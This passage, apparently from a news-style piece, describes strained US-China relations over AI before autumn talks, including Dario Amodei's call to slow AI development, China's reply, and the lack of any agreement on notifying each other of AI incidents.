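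The United States and China would matter most because nearly all the models concerned come from them. The mood before their autumn talks was poor. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the world to slow AI development, though he still hoped to keep democracies ahead. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Donald Trump, who had just called fears of extinction from AI a hoax, was due to discuss AI with Xi in Washington later that month, and analysts expected little. No publicly known agreement from those talks commits the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. On 3 November the NDRC was still asking governments to coordinate their warnings and responses, which suggests that the two countries had not yet arranged to do so.
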